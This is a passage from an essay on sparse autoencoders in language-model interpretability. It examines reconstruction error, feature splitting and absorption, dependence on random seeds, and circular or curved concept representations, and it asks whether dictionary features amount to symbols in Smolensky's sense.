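Another difficulty is recovering tensor products from activations. In one preliminary experiment, a network's hidden state and the tensor product both had 400 numbers, so inverting W seemed possible. The inverse recovered the tensor product from the encoder's output, but not from the network's hidden state. Zhang and McCoy solved the problem by adding a correction that limits very large values in the inverse, and chose its strength using examples with known fillers and roles. They offer "no principled explanations" for why it works.

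The constructed SAEs also seem to store more than the words and their roles. They explained 98–99% of the variance in the language models' vectors, far more than the encoders they were built from. Unless Zhang and McCoy calculated the two sets of scores differently, much of the additional information must be in the exact strengths of the features or in features that are active when their words are absent. Zhang and McCoy do not report how many features were active at once, so it is unclear how sparse these SAEs are.

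### What is new in superposition

The distributed codes of the 1980s already had much of what is now called superposition. Coarse codes spread each item over many units, could represent more items than they had units, and worked only if few items were present at once. Smolensky represented a structure as the sum of vectors for its parts and recovered the parts with linear operations. An atomic feature for "cats-as-subject" is a conjunctive code that gives the combination its own direction instead of its own unit.

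The main difference is that researchers built receptive fields, fillers and roles into the earlier codes, whereas a transformer learns its own directions and researchers have to find out what they represent. Superposition also adds graded values and a much better theory of when a decoder can recover them. This makes it a plausible account of how a transformer could store millions of concepts in a few thousand dimensions.

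Superposition does not add a new solution to the binding problem. Features for whole combinations can record who chases whom, but to treat "cats" the same way whether they chase or are chased, the model needs something that those features share. A tensor product representation provides this as a common filler vector. Superposition is compatible with such a vector but does not require it, so even a complete dictionary of accurately labelled features could be a list of atomic symbols without a syntax.

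## What reconstruction error shows

A complete dictionary would account for everything in an activation vector that affects the transformer's later computation. Existing dictionaries are incomplete because an SAE always leaves some reconstruction error. This suggests an argument for Smolensky's approximation thesis. If features are the network's concepts, and features rebuild its states only roughly, then concepts describe the network only roughly. The strength of this argument depends on how large the error is, what it consists of, and whether Smolensky's thesis is about this kind of error.

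### Measuring the error

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares an SAE with a trivial method that always guesses the average activation vector, x̄:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the SAE does no better than always outputting the average vector. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had an FVU of at most 0.35.

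FVU treats all errors of the same length alike, even if one ruins the model's output and another has no effect. Researchers therefore also replace the activation vector with its reconstruction, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measure how much the next-token loss rises. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. "Loss recovered" compares the rise with the damage from deleting the activation vector altogether:

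loss recovered = (loss after deletion − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss after deletion − original loss)

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0. Setting all its activation vectors at one layer to zero raises the loss to 12.0, while replacing them with their reconstructions raises it to 2.2. The loss recovered is (12.0 − 2.2) ÷ (12.0 − 2.0), or 98%. This score is close to perfect only because zeroing the vectors makes the model useless. A rise of 0.2 means the model typically gives the correct token about 18% less probability than before. If ten times as much training compute lowers the loss of such models by 0.2, using the reconstructions raises the loss as much as cutting the model's training compute by 90%.

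The figures for GPT-4 are very similar. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on its activation vectors. The loss recovered was 98.2%, yet when the reconstructions replaced the original vectors, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Other researchers calculate loss recovered by replacing the activation vector with its average instead of zero, and Shi and colleagues warn that the two versions are not comparable.

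FVU can be just as flattering. In many language models, a few numbers in the activation vectors are enormous, so most of the variance lies along a single direction. An SAE that rebuilds this direction well will have a low FVU even if it does badly everywhere else. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that their SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If the dominant direction accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it perfectly, then:

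FVU outside the dominant direction = overall FVU ÷ (1 − w)

When w is 99.9%, an overall FVU of 0.0003 corresponds to an FVU of 0.3 in the other directions. Across the models Delisle and Tan compared, SAEs with 64 active entries left 12–33% of the variance in those directions unexplained.

### How the error falls with dictionary size

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4 and found that the FVU followed a simple formula, where n is the number of dictionary entries:

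FVU = A × n^(−α) + B

As the dictionary grows, the first term shrinks and B stays the same. All three parameters depend on k, the number of entries active at once. For k = 128, the fitted values imply an FVU of about 0.28 with a million entries, 0.23 with 16 million, and 0.18 with an unlimited number. About three quarters of the error at 16 million entries would therefore remain in a dictionary of any size.

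Gao and colleagues weren't sure at first why there was a constant, but they suggest that activation vectors may contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress. Making a dictionary ten times as large reduced the error by about 45% for activations from GPT-2 small, ignoring the constant, but by only about 9% for random vectors of the same length. The constant also depends on sparsity. For GPT-4, it is 0.20 with 32 active entries and 0.18 with 128.

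A similar formula fits the dictionaries that Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, for a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model. With about 60 active entries, the FVU was about 0.31 for 16,000 dictionary entries and 0.22 for a million. The formula's constant was 0.186, almost exactly what the GPT-4 formula gives for the same sparsity, though the match may be a coincidence, since the models and types of SAE were different.

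A lack of varied training data is unlikely to explain the constant. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports that, for a fixed amount of training, reconstruction improves quickly as researchers add distinct activation vectors, then levels off. This happened in several Llama and Qwen models and several types of SAE.

*The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes the constant as variance that no dictionary can capture at a given sparsity. The measurements don't establish this, because both constants come from extending a curve beyond the largest dictionaries anyone trained. As Shi and colleagues point out, a fitted constant doesn't prove that every other method would leave the same error. Delisle and Tan reduced the error without a larger dictionary or more active entries by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. This lowered the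 error in the other directions by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models they tested.

### What the error contains

Much of the error, which interpretability researchers sometimes call "dark matter", is easy to predict. Suppose an activation vector is (a, b) and the dictionary has an entry only for the first number. The error is then (0, b), which a linear map can calculate exactly from the activation vector. If the dictionary instead has entries for both numbers but the SAE sets any value below 1 to zero, the error equals the value when it is below 1 and is zero otherwise. No linear map can predict that error exactly. The share of the error that a linear map can predict is therefore a rough guide to how much of it comes from missing entries.

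Engels and colleagues fitted such maps to more than 300 SAEs for three language models. Depending on the SAE, the maps explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, averaged over the coordinates of the error vector. They explained less for larger dictionaries, as expected if those dictionaries had learned some of the missing features. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part of the error stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew, but in other layers it shrank somewhat. Large and small dictionaries also reconstructed largely the same tokens poorly.

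To explain this, Engels and colleagues suppose that an activation vector consists of a sparse sum of features and a dense part that no small set of directions can capture. The error would then contain features the dictionary has not learned, the dense part, and mistakes the SAE makes with the features it has learned. They suggest that the unpredictable part consists mostly of the SAE's own mistakes. They checked their estimates on artificial activation vectors, adding known amounts of noise to stand for the dense part and for the SAE's mistakes. The estimates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts. But the check worked only when they built the vectors from a trained SAE's directions and failed with random ones, so its success may depend on how closely the artificial vectors resemble real ones.

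They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The FVU was 0.54 for the predictable part and 0.59 for the unpredictable part, whose features were also slightly harder to label. This difference is small for two parts that are supposed to have different origins. In another experiment, using a stronger algorithm to choose the active entries from an existing dictionary lowered the total error by 3–5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. If that part does consist of the SAE's own mistakes, the main cause would have to be the dictionary's directions or the limit on how many can be active, rather than the encoder.

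### Competing explanations

Smolensky's thesis could explain the persistent error. On this view, the dictionary contains the network's concepts, and the error is whatever the network computes with that is too fine-grained or context-dependent to count as a concept. Alternatively, the transformer may consist entirely of sparse features, some of which SAEs fail to recover but a good enough method would. Some of the transformer's representations may also have a structure that sparse sums of directions can't express, such as a circle with the days of the week arranged in order.

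| Explanation | As methods improve | Structure of the error | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts are only approximate | Some error remains | Fine-grained patterns with no conceptual meaning | Greatest on contradictory or unusual inputs |
| SAEs are poor instruments | The error disappears | Unlearned features and the SAE's own mistakes | Disappears with the error |
| Sparse sums are the wrong code | The error remains for SAEs but disappears for a better code | Patterns that another code can describe | Remains until researchers use the better code |

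SAEs are imperfect. In transformers trained on chess games, linear probes could read properties of the board from the activation vectors almost perfectly, scoring 0.98. The best SAE dictionaries scored 0.48 when researchers looked for one entry that matched each property. The information was available along fixed directions, which SAEs should be good at finding, but they still missed much of it. Delisle and Tan's improvement for Qwen-2.5-7B is further evidence that current methods cause some of the error.

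The constants in the scaling formulas are evidence that larger dictionaries won't be enough, but they don't rule this explanation out. If an SAE makes systematic mistakes with the features it has learned, a larger SAE of the same type may repeat them.

The evidence for structure that sparse sums can't express is less direct. In the work on Gemma 2 9B, the fitted constant was larger than the unpredictable part of the error, so some predictable error would remain even in very large dictionaries. Engels and colleagues' dense part would account for this. *The Geometric Wall* connects differences in scaling between layers to the shapes that activation vectors form. However, Shi and colleagues note that a curved shape alone does not produce a constant error, because adding entries lets a dictionary fit the curve ever more closely.

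Even if this explanation is correct, it doesn't support Smolensky. "Tuesday" is a concept whether the model stores it as a direction or as a point on a circle. A description that included such circles could be conceptual and exact, though an SAE would never produce it.

The approximation thesis correctly predicts that some error remains, but so do the other explanations if current methods are imperfect. More distinctively, it predicts that a conceptual description should work worst under unfavourable conditions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) provides some evidence of this. It derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, and reports that real SAEs met them on the training data but increasingly failed to on less similar data. However, one would expect the same of almost any instrument fitted to a particular set of examples.

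The error's effect on behaviour also does not show whether the model uses anything beyond its features. Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction and found that both parts improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the persistent part is not just noise that the model ignores. But the improvement could come from features the dictionary already contains. If an SAE gives "Golden Gate Bridge" a value of 0.8 when the true value is 1, adding back the missing 0.2 would improve the predictions without adding a new feature.

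Gurnee reported in 2024 that the errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same length, which suggested that they were unusually harmful. According to Engels and colleagues, later studies found no such difference when they compared the errors with changes in the direction from one real activation vector to another. Overall, the evidence supports attributing the errors to a mixture of unlearned features, faults in the SAEs and possibly some structure that sparse sums miss, but none of it specifically favours the approximation thesis.

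### Errors in states and errors in laws

A more basic problem with the argument is that reconstruction error measures how well features describe a single state of the network, while Smolensky's thesis is about laws that relate one state to the next or to the output. A description can be accurate about states without being accurate about laws, and vice versa.

Consider again the network with the state (a, b), in which rounding stops a small b from changing a. Let a be 0 or 1 equally often, and let b be spread evenly between −½ and ½. A dictionary with an entry only for a leaves out all the variation in b, so its FVU is:

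(1/12) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.25

The reconstruction misses a quarter of the variance, but the law that *a* stays the same still holds exactly. If the output depends only on *a*, replacing the state with its reconstruction does not change the output.

Conversely, a network's state can have an exact conceptual description even though the conceptual laws hold only approximately. In Smolensky and Riley's circuit network, the units for current, voltage and resistance describe the network's answer exactly, but that answer can violate Ohm's law if the given information is contradictory.

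In real transformers, too, a direction with high variance can have little influence on the output. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Braun and others in which the direction with the most variance at one place in a language model had no effect on the output, except at the first position in the text. An ordinary SAE used 593 entries for this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

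Small components, by contrast, can matter a great deal. The Jacobian lens assigns directions to words the model could produce. Its developers split the vectors for various concepts into a part that a few of these directions could express and a remainder. The first part typically contained only 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept's vector, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder had this effect in only 5%. A reconstruction that explained 93% of the variance could therefore miss most of what mattered for the answer.

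The rise in next-token loss is a better measure for this purpose because it ignores errors that do not affect the output. But it does not test a law about concepts. After researchers insert the reconstruction, the transformer's remaining layers compute the output using all their weights. If the output never changed, the features would contain everything needed to determine it, which is what exactness requires of a list of features, but nobody would yet have stated how the output follows from the features' meanings. Averaging the loss over ordinary text can also hide failures on rare inputs.

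Gao and colleagues tried a more demanding test on GPT-2 small. They described when each feature was active using short patterns of tokens, some with gaps that any token could fill. They then predicted the features' values from these descriptions, rebuilt the activation vectors from the predictions, and measured the loss. This test penalizes inaccurate descriptions as well as missing features, so it comes closer to testing a description that people could use. The descriptions explained more of the model's behaviour than pairs of adjacent tokens could. That is a low standard, although token patterns are also much cruder than the English labels researchers usually give features.

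Improving the labels and reducing the error are partly separate tasks. Templeton and colleagues observed that setting a feature's weakest activations to zero can make it fit its label better without increasing the reconstruction error much. An SAE with a slightly larger error may therefore give a better conceptual description.

### Why zero error would not establish symbols

An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without finding any meaningful structure, so a perfect reconstruction does not guarantee that the dictionary contains the network's symbols. Gao and colleagues mention an SAE with an unlimited number of entries, only one of which is active at a time. It can have an entry for every direction in which an activation vector could point, so its reconstruction is always perfect.

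If a dictionary had to cover every possible vector with one active entry, keeping the squared error below 1% of the vector's squared length would take 32 entries in two dimensions, at least 480 in three, and more than 10^1000 in a thousand. But it only has to cover the vectors that the transformer actually produces, and for any finite collection of text, one entry per activation vector is enough. Each entry would stand for something like "this token in exactly this passage". It would have no parts and would never be reused in another context, so nobody could state a general rule with it.

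Dorrell shows that the optimal categories in ordinary SAE training also become finer as the dictionary grows. In the limit, each entry covers a single ray, meaning all activation vectors that point the same way and differ only in length. A falling reconstruction error may therefore reflect a more detailed catalogue of states rather than a more complete set of concepts.

An encoder can even reconstruct activations better by using the wrong directions. In experiments that Shi and colleagues discuss, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used artificial activation vectors whose true features were known. Some powerful encoders reconstructed these vectors well but were poor at finding the features. They reduced the error by exploiting overlaps between the true feature directions, without recovering the directions themselves.

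Finally, the same vectors can have several perfect descriptions. Suppose that a model stores a single property along the direction (1, 0). An SAE can rebuild the vector (6, 0) with one entry:

6 × (1, 0) = (6, 0)

It can also use two entries, neither of which points along the direction the model uses:

5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.6, −0.8) = (6, 0)

Both descriptions have zero error. A penalty on total activation would favour the first, whose activations total 6 instead of 10, but a TopK autoencoder has no such penalty and may learn either if its limit allows two entries. Delisle and Tan found that this happens with the dominant direction in language models. SAEs trained from different starting points rebuilt it almost perfectly, but from different sets of entries. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 entries whose removal most damaged the model's predictions had no counterpart in a second SAE trained on the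 same model.

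## Feature splitting, dictionary size and continuous structure

Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activation vectors equally well from different entries. This is a problem for the view that the entries are symbols, because a symbol system needs a determinate inventory. There must be a fact about whether a token is one symbol or several, and whether two tokens are instances of the same symbol. Otherwise, a rule like "from P&Q, write P" has no definite content.

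The tape machine's operation determines its inventory of symbols. A different alphabet, in which "A&" is a single character, could record every mark on the tape correctly, but the machine's one operation would then have to be described as a long list of operations for "A&", "B&" and so on. The machine treats "&" the same way whatever stands next to it, which is a good reason to count "&" as a symbol. A standard SAE learns only from activation vectors, which correspond to the marks on the tape, and not from what later layers do with them. So if dictionaries disagree, the transformer may have no determinate inventory, or it may have one that SAEs fail to find.

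*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete (no features are missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues noticed early on that features change with dictionary size. One of their smaller dictionaries had a feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few other characters. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, an effect called feature splitting. One responded to letters in base64 text, one to digits, and one to base64 that encoded ordinary ASCII characters. The three labels are as accurate as the original one, but a general rule about base64, such as "a space is unlikely to come next",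 now has to be stated three times.

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains in the dictionary. Chanin and others studied it in 2024 using the first letters of words, which make it easy to check whether a feature should be active. As Dorrell recounts, a dictionary could contain one feature for words starting with S and another for the word "short", and the first would unexpectedly stay inactive on "short" because the second had absorbed the information about the first letter. A researcher who looked only at examples that activated the general feature would see nothing wrong with its label.

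In a classical system, a rule about words starting with S applies to "short" because it starts with S. With absorption, a rule about the S feature silently omits some of the words it should cover, and which words it omits depends on the dictionary's other entries.

### What the sparsity objective rewards

A small example shows why training produces both effects. Suppose a transformer represents "animal" along a direction a and whatever is specific to dogs along a perpendicular direction d, both of length 1. Its vector for a dog is a + d, and its vector for any other animal is simply a. An SAE with two entries can describe these vectors perfectly in either of two ways:

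| | Separate entries: a and d | Merged entry: a and (a + d)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text about a dog | Two active entries, with values 1 and 1 | One active entry, with value 1.41 |
| Text about another animal | One active entry, with value 1 | One active entry, with value 1 |

The merged version is sparser for every common type of SAE, because it lowers both the total activation and the number of active entries. But its "animal" entry has to be inactive on dogs. The dot product with a − d is 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs, so an encoder can easily do this. The result is absorption, even though the transformer in the example represents "animal" identically in every case.

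Splitting follows if cats and horses also have directions of their own. Three merged entries, one for each animal, describe every vector with one active entry. Even if the dictionary has room for a fourth entry, training does not favor using it for "animal", since activating "animal" and "dog" together would raise the total activation from 1.41 to 2. The dictionary then has no entry for the general concept, though the concept remains in the geometry, because any two of the merged directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

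The same incentive can merge features that have no such hierarchy. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary needs six entries and activates two of them for a blue square. A larger one can have nine entries, one for each combination, and activate only "blue square".

Dorrell derives a general condition that can separate such effects from properties of the network. For any two entries in an optimal dictionary, one must vary enough across the inputs on which the other is inactive. The required variation depends on the angle between their directions. "Labrador" is never active when "dog" is inactive, so the pair could meet the condition only if both pointed in exactly the same direction. Mutually exclusive categories usually meet it, and both splitting and absorption turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. Independent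 features such as "blue" and "square" can also meet it, so training may converge to them even when a larger dictionary would allow a lower loss.

Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs among 3,700 features in an SAE for GPT-2 small and found none in which one feature was active only when the other was. But an optimal dictionary cannot contain such pairs, so their absence is not evidence that GPT-2 lacks hierarchies. When Dorrell applied the same SAE to French text, such pairs appeared. In one, a feature for French loan words, which is rarely active in English, was active whenever a certain grammatical feature was.

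Two features that look like a pair of symbols may also be one quantity that the SAE had to divide. Sun and others found in 2025 that SAEs for Gemma 2 learned pairs of features that were active on 10–50% of tokens and pointed in opposite directions. The pairs disappeared when the SAE could use negative values. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary gives a graded variable one entry if the variable is active less than half the time, and two opposite entries otherwise.

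Splitting sometimes stops. Dorrell trained a 30-entry dictionary on points arranged in a cross, and it used only four entries, one for each arm. Splitting would also stop in a transformer if all the activation vectors lay along a limited number of rays. This seems unlikely for vectors that combine hundreds of features in different proportions.

These results are about an idealized SAE with a penalty on total activation and no particular encoder, so they apply only loosely to other designs. The conditions they give are also necessary for a dictionary to be optimal, but not sufficient. Still, they show that splitting, absorption and opposite pairs can be explained without assuming anything unusual in the transformer. They do not settle whether the transformer has a stable inventory underneath these effects.

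### Stitching dictionaries together

Before 2025, researchers lacked a systematic way to compare dictionaries of different sizes. A larger dictionary might contain information that a smaller one lacks, or it might describe the same information more finely. To distinguish these cases, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, in which they add entries from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the entry supplies missing information, and they call it a "novel" feature. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and is now adding it twice. They call such an entry a "reconstruction" feature, and can swap it in for the similar entries it duplicates.

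They applied the method to eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted entries in the larger dictionary by their highest cosine similarity to any entry in the smaller one. For GPT-2, they counted an entry as novel if that similarity was below 0.7.

By this standard, 657 of the entries in the dictionary of 1,536 had no counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest entries in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text that activated this entry, the smaller SAE's average squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error also rose on this text, but only from 2.23 to 2.52. So at least part of the smaller SAE's error came from missing features rather than from coarse versions of the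 right ones.

The team could turn each SAE into the next larger one, from 768 entries up to 12,288, by adding the novel entries and then swapping the others group by group. Adding entries increased the average number of active entries, swapping reduced it, and both lowered the error on average.

Novel features are compatible with a determinate inventory, since a small dictionary may be an incomplete list of the transformer's symbols. Reconstruction features are harder to reconcile with one. Some are narrower versions of a single entry in the smaller dictionary, as in the base64 case, but others closely resemble several entries, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can therefore combine the entries of a smaller one, as well as add new entries and divide existing ones more finely.

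### Features made of features

If some entries in large dictionaries are combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and rebuilt each direction from an average of about four. The direction for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The direction for the Android operating system broke down into entries for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

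To check whether these breakdowns were informative, the team gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of the meta-SAE's entries for a feature and asked it to pick that feature out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time in a sample of 1,000, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-SAE's entries were also similar to those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. When the team replaced the meta-SAE's entries with the closest ordinary ones and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. This suggests that many features in the large dictionary are combinations of features in a small one.

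Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones are not atomic, so no dictionary size yields canonical units. They recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all, and note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

The evidence against atomicity is the weaker half of this argument. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it was trained on, and the rest may be specific to individual features. An informative breakdown also does not show that a symbol is complex in the classical sense. "Bachelor" can be defined as "unmarried man", but the word does not contain "unmarried" and "man" as parts. "Einstein" could likewise be a single symbol in the transformer whose direction lies near those of related concepts. To show otherwise, researchers would need evidence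 that later layers use the "scientist" part of the Einstein vector in the same way they use "scientist" elsewhere.

### Dependence on the random seed

The features an SAE learns depend on its random seed as well as its dictionary size. One could argue that there is a right dictionary size, but it is harder to argue that there is a right seed, because the seed only determines the SAE's weights before training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 dictionary entries trained on an MLP layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

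Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which features fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 entries on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order. A feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had an entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The team calls these groups stable and unstable. How large they are depends heavily on the type of SAE:

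| Type of SAE | Average active entries | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct vectors using several different numbers of active entries. Longer training made the features of ordinary TopK autoencoders more stable, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

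Stable features matter more to the reconstruction and the transformer's predictions. Removing a set of them damaged both far more than removing four times as many unstable features, a ratio the team chose because unstable features are active less often. The features most likely to vanish with a new seed also look least like concepts. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively.

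Even the unstable features lie in a region that is largely the same for every seed and has fewer effective dimensions than the stable features occupy. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs often recover the same region but represent it with different axes, just as one plane can have several bases. They tested this on artificial vectors with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared with nearly every seed, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can cause instability, though not that it causes all the instability in real models.

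The findings allow a more modest claim about the inventory, that the transformer has a core vocabulary that most SAEs recover. The team built this vocabulary by pooling the features of several SAEs and keeping those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. But in a randomly initialized GPT-2, the stable features almost disappeared, although their automated labels could still score well. Stability is therefore better evidence of learned structure than a good label.

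Agreement between seeds is limited evidence, however, because all the SAEs had the same size and objective, so they could all share a distortion that the objective causes. If absorption makes "starts with S" inactive on "short" in every run, the feature is stable but faulty. The threshold of 0.7 is also fairly generous. In the earlier example, the merged "dog" direction has a similarity of 0.71 to the pure "animal" direction. If one SAE learned "animal" and another learned only "dog", the test would count them as the same feature.

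### Days on a circle

Axes within a shared region are a poor choice of unit if the region contains a continuous shape. In 2024, Engels, Liao and others found a cluster of SAE features in GPT-2 whose combined reconstructions for the names of weekdays form a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each day is a seventh of a turn further, Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at about (−0.22, 0.97). Sunday is then as close to Monday as Tuesday is, which matches the weekly cycle.

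An SAE can represent this circle in at least two ways. It can use four entries that point along the axes, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Tuesday activates the first at 0.62 and the third at 0.78. Together, the four entries can describe any point on the circle, but no single entry stands for Tuesday. Alternatively, the SAE can use seven entries, one for each day, with only one active at a time. The total activation for Tuesday then falls from about 1.4 to 1, so a sparsity penalty favours the seven entries if the dictionary has room for them.

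In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report similar shapes for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. They call these shapes manifolds (curves or curved surfaces with few dimensions) but leave open whether the representations meet the strict mathematical definition. The shapes also affect the model's behaviour. When the team gradually moved an activation vector from the average position of "Wednesday" to that of "Thursday", the probabilities of the corresponding outputs changed smoothly.

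To see how SAEs handle such shapes, the team trained them on artificial mixtures of known manifolds. Goodfire's summary of its work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, distinguishes three outcomes. In "compact capture", a small group of entries serves as coordinates for the whole shape. In "shattering", each entry covers its own spot on the shape. In "dilution", which lies between these, a larger group of entries covers the shape in partly overlapping regions. Real SAEs mostly show dilution. On the temperature curve, for example, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end and a feature for extreme heat at the other.

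Curved shapes would also explain some of the dependence on seeds. Many different sets of overlapping features can cover the same curve, and SAEs with different starting weights may learn different sets that work equally well. Bhalla and colleagues add that steering with a single feature can be unreliable because it pushes the activation vector off the curve rather than along it.

### Whether a tile can be a symbol

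A dictionary feature for Tuesday is a good candidate for a symbol. The week already has seven separate days, so the boundaries between the features for those days are not arbitrary. Seven separate features do not encode the order of the days, but neither do the written words "Monday" and "Tuesday", and a classical system would store the order in its rules.

The transformer may rely on the circular arrangement of the days of the week. On a circle, adding two days is the same rotation whatever the starting day, while a system with seven unrelated symbols would need some other way to store their order, such as a table. If the transformer does compute with rotations, a description in terms of features that each cover part of the circle could still predict its answers, but explaining how it reaches them would require describing the circle as a whole.

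Temperature has no natural number of tiles. Vague boundaries alone do not stop a tile from being a symbol, since people reason well with vague words like "cold" and "hot". The way tiles combine is a bigger problem. Suppose one tile is most active at 0 °C and its neighbour at 20 °C, and both are half active at 10 °C. Together they represent 10 °C, although neither is labelled with that temperature. The represented temperature depends on the ratio of their activations, whereas a classical rule depends on which tokens are present.

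A tile could still function as a symbol if later layers responded in the same way to every temperature within it, much as digital circuits treat a range of voltages as a 1. The smooth change between "Wednesday" and "Thursday" is only weak evidence against this, because a transformer's output always varies continuously with its activations. It would be more informative to measure how evenly the change is spread along the path. An abrupt change near the middle would suggest that the transformer distinguishes days as discrete items, even though it stores them on a circle.

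One could instead treat the whole shape as the unit. Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of features that tend to activate together or exclude one another, and recover the shape that each group covers. They consider this the best option for now, but unreliable because some features respond to several unrelated things.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, build shapes into the dictionary from the start. In their autoencoders, an entry's value is a weighted sum of squared dot products with several directions. An entry with two perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂ of length 1 can cover an entire circle, since every point at angle θ on a circle of radius 1 gives the same value:

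(v₁ · x)² + (v₂ · x)² = cos²θ + sin²θ = 1

Such an entry could stand for "day of the week", with the position on the circle specifying which day. In the language model Qwen 3.5, entries that combined several directions reconstructed activations better than entries with one direction. But the individual entries were no more stable than those of ordinary SAEs. When the team varied only the sparsity penalty, entries agreed by 15–50%, while the overall space they covered agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. The team has not yet tested whether changing these entries changes the model's behaviour as expected.

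If researchers found a stable list of shapes, they would have a definite set of variables for the transformer, such as "day" and "temperature", each with a continuous range of values. Even an exact description in those terms would look more like the equations of physics, which relate quantities, than like a program that manipulates discrete symbols.

### Vocabularies with several grains

Defenders of features can point out that natural languages also have coarse and fine terms. English has "animal", "dog" and "corgi", and nobody concludes from this that its vocabulary is indeterminate. A small dictionary might be like a beginner's vocabulary and a large one like an expert's. This is a good answer to splitting itself, since it explains how "base64" and "digits in base64" can both be legitimate features.

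The comparison with English does not resolve the problem of absorption, however. An English speaker who learns the word "corgi" still counts corgis as dogs. Both words apply to the same animal, which makes general rules about dogs useful. In a flat dictionary, a specific feature often takes over some of the cases that the general feature should cover. English speakers also share a vocabulary that they use, whereas researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary. The comparison therefore gives reason to expect features at several levels of detail, but it does not show which levels the transformer uses.

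Matryoshka SAEs are designed to keep the general terms by requiring the early entries to reconstruct activations on their own. In the animal example, suppose the first portion of the dictionary contains only "animal". On a dog, whose vector is a + d, the squared error for that portion is 2 if the entry is inactive and 1 if it is active at 1. Training therefore favors keeping "animal" active on dogs, which works against absorption. The entries also acquire a rough order, from general to specific. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Wang and others in which ordering a dictionary similarly made it more consistent across runs. But the researcher still decides how large each portion is, and nothing in the dictionary records that a dog is an animal.

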